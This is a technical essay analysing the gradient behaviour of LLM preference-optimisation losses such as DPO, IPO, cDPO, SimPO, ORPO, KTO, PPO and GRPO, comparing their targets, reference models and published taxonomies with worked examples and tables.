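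At the resting point, DPO's implicit reward gives the preferred answer a 95 per cent chance of winning, which matches the judges' vote because DPO fits a Bradley-Terry model. DPO's margin has no limit only when the labels are unanimous, because no finite difference in reward corresponds to a probability of 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their case for IPO on such certain preferences. The resting point rises slowly as label noise becomes rarer, from 69 with one reversed label in a thousand to 138 with one in a million.

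The averaging is exact if the same pair appears with both labels, but in most datasets each pair has only one label, which may be wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that the errors are independent and replace the individual labels with their average, which they describe as exact for large samples. This holds only if the network treats mislabelled pairs like the others. A network with enough capacity to memorise the mislabelled pairs could widen their margins without limit in the wrong direction, and those of the correctly labelled pairs in the right direction, without ever coming near the predicted resting point.

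### Building a target into a saturating loss

Label smoothing avoids this difficulty, because it applies both labels to every pair on purpose. cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the loss

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

and its gradient weight is the averaged weight above, pair by pair, with no assumption about how errors are distributed. So cDPO has a finite target of 29 at $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The running pair, at 10, still gets a push of 0.022.

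Like IPO, cDPO pushes the margin up when it is below the target and pulls it back when it is above, but cDPO's pull is weak. It never exceeds $\beta\varepsilon=0.005$, however far the margin overshoots, whereas IPO's grows steadily with the distance. Below the target, cDPO's push can reach 0.095. Close to the target, the remaining distance takes about 1,460 units of time to halve under cDPO, compared with 35 under IPO in the scaling used here.

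TPO-S, a method by Xu and colleagues, applies the same smoothing to SimPO. SimPO's reference-free score is the answer's average log-probability per token, here $s$. With $\delta=\beta(s_w-s_l-\mu)$, the TPO-S loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\delta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives SimPO, which has no resting point. Xu and colleagues choose $\beta=0.1$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ and quote a target of about 29. In their formula, that number applies to $s_w-s_l-\mu$, so it is a difference per token. If both answers in the running pair had forty tokens, their scores after training would be −1.05 and −1.25, a difference of 0.2, while the resting point is almost 30. At that distance, the smoothing weakens SimPO's push to widen the difference by about a tenth but does not reverse it. With $\beta=2$, the resting point would be about 2, which an ordinary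 run could reach. The finite target is mathematically sound, but it is doubtful that it shapes training at the published settings.

The constant $\mu$ (the SimPO loss is often written with $\gamma=\beta\mu$ instead) goes by the name of target margin, and Raheja and Pochhi list it as SimPO's form of regularisation. It isn't a target in IPO's sense. Subtracting a constant $m$ inside the logistic loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta h-m)$, gives the weight

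$$w(h)=\beta\,\sigma(m-\beta h)$$

which is positive for every $h$. The curve has moved to the right by $m/\beta$ and is otherwise the same as DPO's. With $m=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the running pair would get a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.027, so the added margin makes the push last longer. Growth remains logarithmic and ends up about ten points higher at any late time.

The reward-model loss in Llama 2 included a term of this kind, with a larger $m$ for pairs in which annotators saw a clearer difference. Xu and colleagues describe the term as a change to the DPO loss, but their objection also applies to the reward-model loss: a shift of this kind cannot make the weight change sign, whereas smoothing can.

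Xu and colleagues also wanted to repair a weakness of IPO. A straight line has no limit, so a pair 100 points beyond its target pulls twenty times as hard as one 5 points beyond, and a few such outliers can dominate a batch. Their second method, TPO-H, cuts the line off on both sides:

$$w(\Delta)=\begin{cases}c&\text{if }\Delta^*-\Delta>c\\ \Delta^*-\Delta&\text{if }|\Delta^*-\Delta|\le c\\ -c&\text{if }\Delta^*-\Delta<-c\end{cases}$$

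Here $\Delta$ is the policy's own margin, since TPO-H has no reference model either, and $\Delta^*$ is the target margin. With a target of 5 and $c=2$, the running pair's margin of 8 would get a weight of −2 instead of −3, and a margin of 105 would also get −2 instead of −100. Integrating this weight gives the Huber loss, which statisticians use to keep outliers from distorting a regression. The loss is quadratic near the target and linear farther away on either side.

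If $c$ is very large, TPO-H is IPO without the reference model. As $c$ approaches zero, the parabola shrinks to a point. Xu and colleagues describe this limit as a hinge-style loss, but it resembles a hinge only below the target, where both losses have a constant gradient. Above the target, the hinge's gradient is zero, while TPO-H still pulls the margin back down.

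## What does a reference model constrain?

The effect of a reference model depends on where it enters the objective. PPO, as used in RLHF, applies a KL penalty to answers the policy has just generated. DPO, IPO and KTO put the log-ratio $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ inside the loss, compute it on answers from the dataset, and add no separate penalty. SimPO and ORPO use no reference model. TPO-H also drops the reference model but keeps IPO's pull towards a target, so loss shape and reference model can be chosen separately.

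DPO's derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective, but this is a poor guide to what happens during training. Many papers treat DPO's log-ratio as PPO's penalty in another form. For example, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that DPO incorporates the KL constraint implicitly, with strength $\beta$, which is true of the derivation.

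### A penalty on the policy's own answers

Suppose again that a prompt has only two possible answers, whose rewards differ by $\Delta r$. Differentiating the RLHF objective with respect to the policy's margin gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)\,\big[\Delta r-\beta h\big]$$

The bracket is zero at $h=\Delta r/\beta$, positive below that point and negative above it. With $\Delta r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the relative margin settles at 10, which is the running pair's margin. If a policy overshoots to 30, the $\beta h$ term, which comes from the reference model, pulls it back. Without that term, the margin would grow forever.

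Xu and colleagues derive the same resting point for PPO with a KL penalty but without clipping. Their equation leaves out the factor $\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)$, so it predicts that the policy approaches this point at a steady exponential rate. With an ordinary policy gradient, a policy that has nearly settled on one answer returns very slowly, because this factor falls from 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely to about 0.0003 at a policy margin of 8.

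### A log-ratio inside the loss

Writing out the relative margin in DPO's gradient weight gives

$$w_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta m_\theta\big)$$

The reference model is frozen, so $\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed number for each pair. The loss is therefore a logistic loss on the policy's own margin minus a constant, which, like Llama 2's margin term, can't change the weight's sign. For a given pair, the reference model sets the zero point for the policy's margin, but nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

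IPO pulls the policy back because its loss is a parabola. The reference model only determines where the parabola's lowest point lies. KTO's formula explicitly contains a KL divergence, the reference point $z_0$, but Ethayarajh and colleagues pass no gradient through it, so it shifts the curve without penalising anything.

### When one answer always wins

When judges disagree, DPO's margin comes to rest, and a larger $\beta$ leaves the policy closer to the reference, as the derivation promises. When they are unanimous, there is no resting point at any $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built their objection to DPO on this case. The best policy of the RLHF objective satisfies

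$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\;e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}$$

and since a certain preference implies an infinite difference in reward, the exponential vanishes for every finite $\beta$. DPO's optimum therefore gives the rejected answer zero probability, however strong the KL constraint was meant to be and however much the reference model favoured that answer. Under IPO, with its finite target, the exponential becomes $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$, which is never zero. If the reference model considers two answers equally likely and there are no others, IPO's optimum gives the rejected one a probability of 0.7 per cent at $\tau=0.1$ and 38 per cent at $\tau=1$.

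Small samples often make a preference look certain. If 80 per cent of judges prefer an answer and three of them vote, all three choose it about half the time. Many public datasets record one vote per pair, so every preference in the data is certain. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two answers and one label per prompt, the minimiser of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model at any regularisation strength, though the minimiser of the IPO loss still does. RLHF is less affected because its separate reward model, a real network trained for a finite time, assigns a finite difference in reward, which the KL penalty can counterbalance.

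DPO-trained models nevertheless stay fairly close to their starting points, because training begins at the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps. A larger $\beta$ also makes the gradient shrink sooner. In the one-pair equation from the previous section, the relative margin after a million units of time is about 92 at $\beta=0.1$ and 14 at $\beta=1$. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that early stopping or weight decay breaks the strict link between the DPO loss and the RLHF objective. The derivation of that link assumes that the policy can reach the unconstrained optimum, which early stopping and weight decay are meant to prevent.

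### Answers outside the dataset

Both DPO and IPO control only the ratio between two recorded answers. Suppose that the reference model gives the preferred and the rejected answer a probability of almost one half each, and gives a piece of nonsense one in a million. The nonsense isn't in the dataset. Two policies both reach a relative margin of 10:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Nonsense | KL divergence from the reference |
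|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | under 0.000001 | 0.7 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 0.99 | 13.6 |

The two policies have identical DPO losses. Their IPO losses are also identical, because IPO's finite target is a target for the same ratio. An explicit KL penalty does distinguish them, because policy B writes nonsense 99 times out of 100, and each nonsense response has a very large log-ratio. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty lowers policy B's reward by 1.36 points on average.

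Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) worked out this coverage argument in *The Importance of Online Data*. If comparisons linked every possible answer to every other, the ratios would determine all the probabilities, because probabilities sum to one. Offline methods such as DPO need this full coverage for a guarantee. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty needs coverage only of policies near the reference, because the penalty keeps the trained policy near it. Song and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on freshly generated answers.

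No dataset covers every possible fifty-token answer, so a model's behaviour on the answers left out depends on how training generalises. A network that has learned to prefer careful medical answers probably won't switch to nonsense, because its parameters link the probabilities of related texts. If it did, the DPO loss would not reflect the change.

### The critique and remedy of explicit preference optimisation

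Hu and colleagues criticise a still broader family of losses, which includes DPO, IPO and all the losses of Tang and colleagues. When the reference model answers some prompts ideally and others badly, training should improve the bad answers and leave the ideal ones unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that if a minimiser of any loss in the family improves on the reference model's bad answers, it also departs from the ideal on the prompts the reference model already answered ideally.

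DPO's loss takes no account of how good the reference model already is. If 73 per cent of judges prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model writes A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27, the reference already matches the judges, with a log-probability margin of about 1. DPO measures the policy's margin relative to that one, and with $\beta=0.1$ its loss is lowest at a relative margin of about 10. The policy's own margin is then about 11, which makes A about 60,000 times as likely as B.

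As the KL penalty weakens, DPO (with mixed labels) and IPO both approach a policy that gives only the single best answer. Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one whose probabilities match the judges' votes. The RLHF objective instead maximises reward, so a policy that almost always gives the more popular answer does well. That might be fine for an assistant answering questions about medicines, but it would be a loss for one writing stories. Hu and colleagues also say that the priority depends on the application.

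Their remedy, EXPO, drops the log-ratio and states both wishes separately. One version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\Big(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The left-hand term equals $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, which is DPO's loss at $\beta=1$ without the reference. The right-hand term is, up to a constant, the KL divergence in the opposite direction from RLHF's. It rewards the policy for still being able to produce the reference model's answers. Developers can generate these answers in advance, without labelling them.

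With only two possible answers, both terms are cross-entropies and the minimum is easy to find. If a share $p$ of judges prefers $y_w$ and the reference model gives it probability $q$, the policy settles at

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\frac{p+\lambda q}{1+\lambda}$$

a weighted average of the vote and the reference. If the two agree, as in the example above, the policy stays put whatever $\lambda$ is. A single unanimous label no longer drives the margin to infinity either: with $p=1$, $q=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$ the policy stops at 0.95. In effect the reference model supplies the label smoothing that cDPO applies by hand. The extra term also responds to nonsense. The opposite KL divergence is 4.3 for policy A and 8.9 for policy B.

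Another version of EXPO regresses the policy's pairwise preference $\sigma(m_\theta)$ directly on such an average:

$$\Big(\sigma(m_\theta)-\big[\lambda\,\sigma(m_{\mathrm{ref}})+1-\lambda\big]\Big)^2,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

This loss has the same attractive minimum but a weakness when $m_\theta$ is a margin between whole answers. Its gradient contains the factor $\sigma(m_\theta)\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is 0.0003 at a margin of 8 and less than one in a billion at −21, so training would hardly change the margin of a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong.

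The controlled experiments agree with the theory, as expected, since they satisfy its assumptions. With three possible answers, true preferences in the ratio 6:3:1 and a very small $\lambda$, EXPO recovered the three proportions, while DPO, IPO and a DPO variant with another divergence put all the probability on one answer. Hu and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on film reviews. With GPT-4 as the judge, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. These win rates are encouraging, but they can't show that the preservation property caused the improvement.

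### When the reference model ranks the pair wrongly

Suppose the reference margin on a pair is −21 and the policy's margin has risen to −1. The policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, but the relative margin is already 20. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's gradient weight on the pair has dropped from 0.05 to 0.012, so most of it is gone before the policy ranks the two answers correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction and proposes HyPO, a one-line fix that replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative, making the relative margin $m_\theta-\max(0,m_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

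| Gradient weight at policy margin −1, β = 0.1 | Reference margin −21 | −2 | 0 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| HyPO | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| Logistic loss without a reference | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 61,000 pairs, the reference margin was negative for roughly 45 per cent of pairs even when the reference was a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO. A better reference makes negative margins less common but doesn't eliminate them.

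In a comparison that changed only the loss, HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9 to 60.4 per cent. The full recipe also uses a SimPO-trained reference and adds a fixed margin of 10. It beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across the Llama 3 results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one of its own. Without either addition, it still led by 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for about half the gain.

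"Premature" implies a fault in DPO, though, when DPO is doing what its derivation prescribes. If 88 per cent of judges prefer the better answer, the optimal relative margin under the RLHF objective at $\beta=0.1$ is 20, so with a reference margin of −21 the optimal policy margin is −1. The complaint is therefore about the KL constraint. Length also affects these margins, since a preferred answer with fifteen more tokens can easily have a log-probability 21 points lower without the model rating it worse in any useful sense. And where a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other answer, HyPO trains the policy more strongly towards the worse answer, a risk that the paper acknowledges.

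### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO removes the reference model and, with it, the reference's allowance for length: a long answer has a low probability under both models, and the log-ratio cancels much of that. SimPO divides by length instead. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, give its loss as

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,(s_w-s_l)-\gamma\Big),\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

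where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ a constant. Suppose that the preferred answer in the running pair has 20 tokens and the rejected one 25. After training their scores are $-42/20=-2.1$ and $-50/25=-2.0$. The policy makes the preferred answer 3,000 times as probable as a whole, yet its length-normalised margin is −0.1. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ the factor $\sigma(\gamma-\beta(s_w-s_l))$ is 0.77, down from 0.88 at the start of training. SimPO thus pushes at nearly nine tenths of its initial strength, where DPO pushes at little more than half.

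Normalising by length changes the direction of the update as well as its size. Every loss of the form $\Phi(\beta h)$ raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's with equal weight. SimPO divides each weight by the length of its answer, so here the 20-token answer's weight is a quarter larger than the 25-token one's. Comparing DPO with SimPO therefore varies the reference, the length correction and the offset at once.

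ORPO, by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is

$$-s_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w}-\log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right),\qquad P_i=e^{s_i}$$

The quantity $P/(1-P)$ is the odds of an answer, where $P$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The running pair has $P_w=0.122$ and $P_l=0.135$, so the log odds ratio is −0.11 and the preference term is 0.75 before weighting. The supervised term is 2.1. When the preference term is weighted by $\lambda=0.1$, the supervised term pushes the preferred answer up about seventeen times as hard. ORPO has no reference model, but its supervised term still constrains the policy by tying it to the preferred answers in the dataset.

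Removing the reference can let a model drift much further from its starting point. In a run on 500 mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model grew 214-fold with SimPO and 2.6-fold with DPO. The figures were 418 and 2.3 on the full MATH dataset, and 24 and 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They attribute the difference to DPO's frozen reference. But SimPO also differs in its length correction and offset, so the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that SimPO drifts more than DPO when each is run in its usual form.

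### Does a frozen reference make gradients fade faster?

Xu and colleagues also claim that a frozen reference becomes stale as the policy moves away from it, and that this makes DPO's gradient decay in addition to the decay from a growing margin. They argue that SimPO avoids the additional decay because its offset is fixed.

But DPO's offset is fixed too. The weight of the logistic loss is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta m_\theta)$ with a reference and $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ without one. At large margins both shrink in proportion to $e^{-\beta m_\theta}$, and the ratio of the first to the second approaches the constant $e^{\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. This constant is 0.82 for the running pair and 0.12 for a reference margin of −21. For a reference margin of +21 it is 8.2, which means the frozen reference makes the gradient stronger. The reference therefore changes the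 size of the weight by a different factor for each pair, but not the rate at which it decays. An appendix to the same paper notes that the reference shifts the initial condition and leaves the form of the solution unchanged.

They do have an experiment that seems to support the claim. They replaced DPO's reference with a copy of the current policy every so many steps and measured how often the policy ranked pairs correctly:

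| Reference model | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 50 |
| Refreshed every 2,000 steps | 68 |
| Refreshed every 1,000 steps | 71 |
| Refreshed every 500 steps | 71 |
| Refreshed every 200 steps | 73 |
| None (SimPO) | 75 |

A refresh sets the relative margin to zero and restores the weight to $\beta/2$. This undoes the decay in weight that occurs as the margin grows, which also happens in SimPO. Reference mismatch is enough to explain the result. Accuracy here depends on the sign of the policy's own margin, and under a frozen reference, pairs whose own margin starts far below zero lose most of their weight before that margin crosses zero. A refresh gets those margins moving again. A run with a smaller $\beta$ or more steps might have achieved something similar, but the published comparison includes neither.

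### References that move

Each refresh also discards the previous anchor. In the one-pair equation at $\beta=0.1$, the margin rises by 10 in the first 272 units of time. Refreshing the reference every 272 units adds another 10 each time, so the margin grows linearly instead of logarithmically. After 2,209 units it has risen by about 81, compared with 30 under a frozen reference.

A gentler option is to let the reference follow the policy part of the way. Xu and colleagues look for the reference that is closest, in a weighted sum of KL divergences, to both the current policy and the starting model $\pi_0$. The answer is a geometric mixture,

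$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(y)^{\alpha}$$

Its margin is $(1-\alpha)\,m_0+\alpha\,m_\theta$, where $m_0$ is the starting model's margin. Substituting this into DPO and passing no gradient through the reference gives the weight

$$w=\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(1-\alpha)(m_\theta-m_0)\big)$$

So a reference that follows the policy in exactly this way amounts to frozen-reference DPO with a weight that falls more slowly. At $\alpha=0.5$ the running pair's weight would be 0.038 instead of 0.027. At $\alpha=1$ the weight stays at $\beta/2$ for every pair. Xu and colleagues call that end of the range SimPO-like, but SimPO's weight still falls as the policy's margin grows.

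Published methods move the reference less exactly. TR-DPO updates it during training, and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports that it beat DPO in all four settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, by 1.4 to 7.5 points after correction for length. α-DPO interpolates between the fine-tuned starting model and the evolving policy. Cho and colleagues found that it beat DPO on all four of their models, though by a tenth of a point on one. On GSM8K, however, a Mistral model scored 29.3 after α-DPO, compared with 41.8 after DPO and 36.6 after SimPO, which has no reference. The three methods ranked in the same order on a Llama 3 model. A moving reference can evidently preserve older skills less well than no reference.

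### Anchors in parameter space

GAPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, builds a new anchor for every batch. It starts from SimPO's length-normalised margin, here $M_i$ for pair $i$, and averages it over the batch. It then takes a step of fixed length $\rho$ in the direction in which this average falls fastest:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta-\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}M_j(\theta)$$

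The model at $\tilde\theta$ is used only for comparison. The anchor gap $\Gamma_i=M_i(\theta)-M_i(\tilde\theta)$ measures how much the step to $\tilde\theta$ lowers a pair's margin. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Gamma_i-\gamma)$, with no gradient through the anchor. Each pair therefore has weight $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Gamma_i)$, which is smaller for pairs whose margins fall more.

For small $\rho$, the gap is roughly $\rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta M_i\rVert\cos\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the angle between the pair's gradient and the batch's, so it doesn't include the margin itself. The anchor also stays at distance $\rho$ from the current policy, so it can't keep the policy near any starting point. GAPO regulates which pairs drive the update, and its anchor is a reference only in a loose sense.

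It still did well on AlpacaEval 2.0. On a Mistral model, its length-controlled win rate over three further training seeds was 34.5 per cent, compared with 31.4 for SimPO. It also led the other methods on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, in some cases by smaller amounts. Its GSM8K score on Mistral was 40.3, close to DPO's. With a fifth of the labels reversed, it scored 27.8, compared with 25.1 for SimPO and 27.4 for Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels.

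The explanation for this robustness is less convincing. A mislabelled pair's gradient should tend to oppose the rest of its batch, which makes $\cos\phi_i$ negative and the weight larger. Cho and colleagues observe the opposite in their noisy runs, where mislabelled pairs cluster among those with large gaps. Something other than the gradient's direction, presumably its size or the curvature, must dominate in those runs.

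### Constraints on hidden states

Jiang and colleagues object to measuring distance by token probabilities in the first place. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words and mean nearly the same, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter. Their method, GANPO, compares hidden states, the activations of the model's final layer. It adds a penalty to any offline preference loss:

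$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the distributions of hidden states in the policy and in the reference model. Nobody has a formula for these distributions, so GANPO borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to tell real samples from another network's imitations. At each step both models process the preferred and the rejected answer, which yields four sets of hidden states. A discriminator for preferred answers learns to score the reference model's states above the policy's, and the policy's above the reference model's states for rejected answers. Another discriminator does the corresponding job for rejected answers. Each judges a state against the average score of the opposing group, which makes training more stable. The policy then updates on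 the preference loss plus a term that rewards it for making its states hard to distinguish from the reference model's.

GANPO's penalty is an explicit constraint, and because DPO's log-ratio constrains the model so little, the penalty probably adds a constraint where there was hardly any. Jiang and colleagues report consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 across several architectures, better robustness to sampling noise and shifts in the data, and similar results on other tasks, for modest extra computation. The penalty has to remain partial, because if every final-layer state matched the reference model's and the output layer stayed the same, every token probability would also match and the model would have learned nothing. GANPO also takes its hidden states from answers in the preference dataset, so the coverage argument applies to it as it does to DPO.

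## Where does each method fall, and do other classifications agree?

The formulas in the preceding sections are enough to classify eleven common methods. In the table, a method has a finite target if training on a single pair raises the margin when it is below some finite value and lowers it when it is above that value. This test assumes a unanimous label for the pairwise methods and fixed rewards for PPO and GRPO.

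| Method | Loss shape | Reference model | Finite target | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic, saturating | Yes | No | Pairs |
| cDPO | Logistic with label smoothing | Yes | Yes | Pairs, assumed error rate |
| IPO | Squared, non-saturating | Yes | Yes | Pairs |
| SLiC | Hinge, plus a supervised term | No | No, but the hinge stops pushing at a threshold | Pairs, texts to imitate |
| KTO | Bell-shaped weight on each answer | Yes | No | Single answers marked desirable or undesirable |
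| SimPO | Logistic, saturating | No | No | Pairs |
| ORPO | Logistic, plus a supervised term | No | No | Pairs |
| PPO with KL penalty | Policy gradient, roughly linear in the margin | Yes | Yes | Prompts, a reward, the policy's own answers |
| GRPO | Policy gradient with group-normalised rewards | Yes in the original, no in some variants | Only with a KL penalty | Prompts, a reward, groups of the policy's own answers |
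| TPO-S | Logistic with label smoothing | No | Yes | Pairs, assumed error rate |
| TPO-H | Huber | No | Yes | Pairs |

Six of the rows follow directly from the gradient weights. The weights are always positive for DPO and SimPO, and they cross zero for cDPO, IPO, TPO-S and TPO-H. DPO, cDPO, SimPO and TPO-S are a convenient set for experiments because they use the same logistic curve and cover every combination of with or without a reference model and with or without a finite target. In one passage Xu and colleagues count SimPO among the methods with a finite target, but under their own theory it has none.

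### SLiC, ORPO and KTO

SLiC's place depends on which version of its loss is used. Raheja and Pochhi write it with DPO's reference log-ratios, as Tang and colleagues do. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) lists it among the losses that use only the policy's probabilities. The table follows this second classification because the original SLiC had no reference model.

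ORPO has no reference model either, but its supervised term pulls the policy toward the preferred answers. This term doesn't give the margin a target. With only two possible answers, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\sigma(m_\theta)$, so the supervised loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is a logistic loss on the policy's margin and always widens it. The term also doesn't replace a reference model, which keeps the policy near its starting point. If the starting model would rarely have written the preferred answers, the supervised term moves the policy away from it.

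Xu and colleagues list KTO's reference as "implicit (KL term)", while Raheja and Pochhi say that KTO uses a reference model. The formula supports Raheja and Pochhi, because both the log-ratio $r$ and the reference point $z_0$ require the reference model's probabilities. The word "implicit" fits only KTO's regularisation, since no gradient passes through $z_0$.

KTO also differs from DPO in a way that the yes-or-no columns hide. When some labels are wrong, DPO acquires a resting point. For KTO, suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed and that both kinds of example have the same weight $\lambda$. Holding $z_0$ fixed, the average weight is

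$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\lambda\beta\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)-\varepsilon\,\lambda\beta\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\lambda\beta\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)$$

which is positive for every $a$ as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Five per cent of reversed labels slow KTO by a tenth and leave it without a target, whereas they stop DPO at a relative margin of 29 when $\beta=0.1$.

### PPO and GRPO

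Xu and colleagues class both PPO and IPO as linear because, in their equation, the push is proportional to the distance from the target. They limit this to PPO with a KL penalty and no clipping, since a clipped objective has no such closed form.

PPO with a KL penalty still has a target when it is clipped. At the target, the difference in reward and the KL penalty cancel, so the advantages are zero and there is nothing to clip. Clipping limits how far the policy can move in one round of sampling. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a forty-token answer has gained $40\log1.2\approx7.3$ in log-probability by the time the incentive to raise it further has disappeared on all its tokens. The next round starts from a new snapshot of the policy. Without the KL penalty, PPO has no finite target, with or without clipping.

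The two taxonomies directly disagree only on GRPO, which Xu and colleagues classify as having no reference model and Raheja and Pochhi classify as having one. The original objective in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts a KL penalty towards a reference model, so Raheja and Pochhi are right about the method as first published. Later versions often omit the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 successor, drops the reference model entirely, as Xu and colleagues note. For their own GRPO runs, they report eight answers per prompt and binary rewards but no KL coefficient, so their entry may describe the version they ran.

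GRPO has a finite target only with a KL penalty. Take a prompt with one right answer (reward 1) and one wrong answer (reward 0). If $k$ of the $K$ answers sampled in a group are right, the normalised advantages push up the margin between the right and wrong answers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. This push is positive for a mixed group and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, so without a KL penalty nothing pushes the margin back down and it never settles at a finite value.

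Once the policy is nearly always right, almost every mixed group contains a single wrong answer, and the average push is about $(1-p)\sqrt{K-1}$. The KL penalty of the RLHF objective pulls back with about $\beta(1-p)h$. The two balance at

$$h\approx\frac{\sqrt{K-1}}{\beta}$$

which is about 26 for groups of eight and $\beta=0.1$. The exact value depends on how an implementation estimates the KL term. Xu and colleagues describe DAPO as converging to a bounded margin, but they offer no derivation, and this calculation suggests otherwise for any group-normalised method without a penalty.

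GRPO's training signal also weakens as more groups contain only right or only wrong answers, since such groups provide no signal. This effect is separate from the loss curve. Xu and colleagues point out that the chance of such a group is $p^K+(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance that the policy answers correctly and $K$ is the group size. For groups of eight, that is 0.8 per cent when the policy is right half the time and 66 per cent when it is right 95 per cent of the time.

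### Pushing answers down

The third axis in Xu and colleagues' taxonomy is whether a method has "targeted repulsion", meaning that its loss explicitly lowers the probability of particular answers. Repulsion is implicit if such answers lose probability only because all probabilities must sum to one, as in supervised fine-tuning and its relatives that train on a model's own successful answers. All eleven methods in the table have targeted repulsion, so this axis separates preference training from supervised training but does little to distinguish preference methods from one another, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

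They support the distinction with a theorem about two-answer policies. Under SFT the margin grows at a rate proportional to the rejected answer's probability, $\pi_\theta(y_l)$. Under DPO the rate is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. With a reference model that is indifferent between the answers, the rates are:

| Speed of the margin when the rejected answer has probability | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
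|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

SFT starts ten times faster than DPO at $\beta=0.1$ and later almost stops, while DPO keeps going. Xu and colleagues attribute this to targeted repulsion, but the difference in the theorem comes from the value of $\beta$, because DPO at $\beta=1$ behaves exactly like SFT. With two answers, raising the probability of one lowers the other's, and the SFT loss is the logistic loss on the policy's margin.

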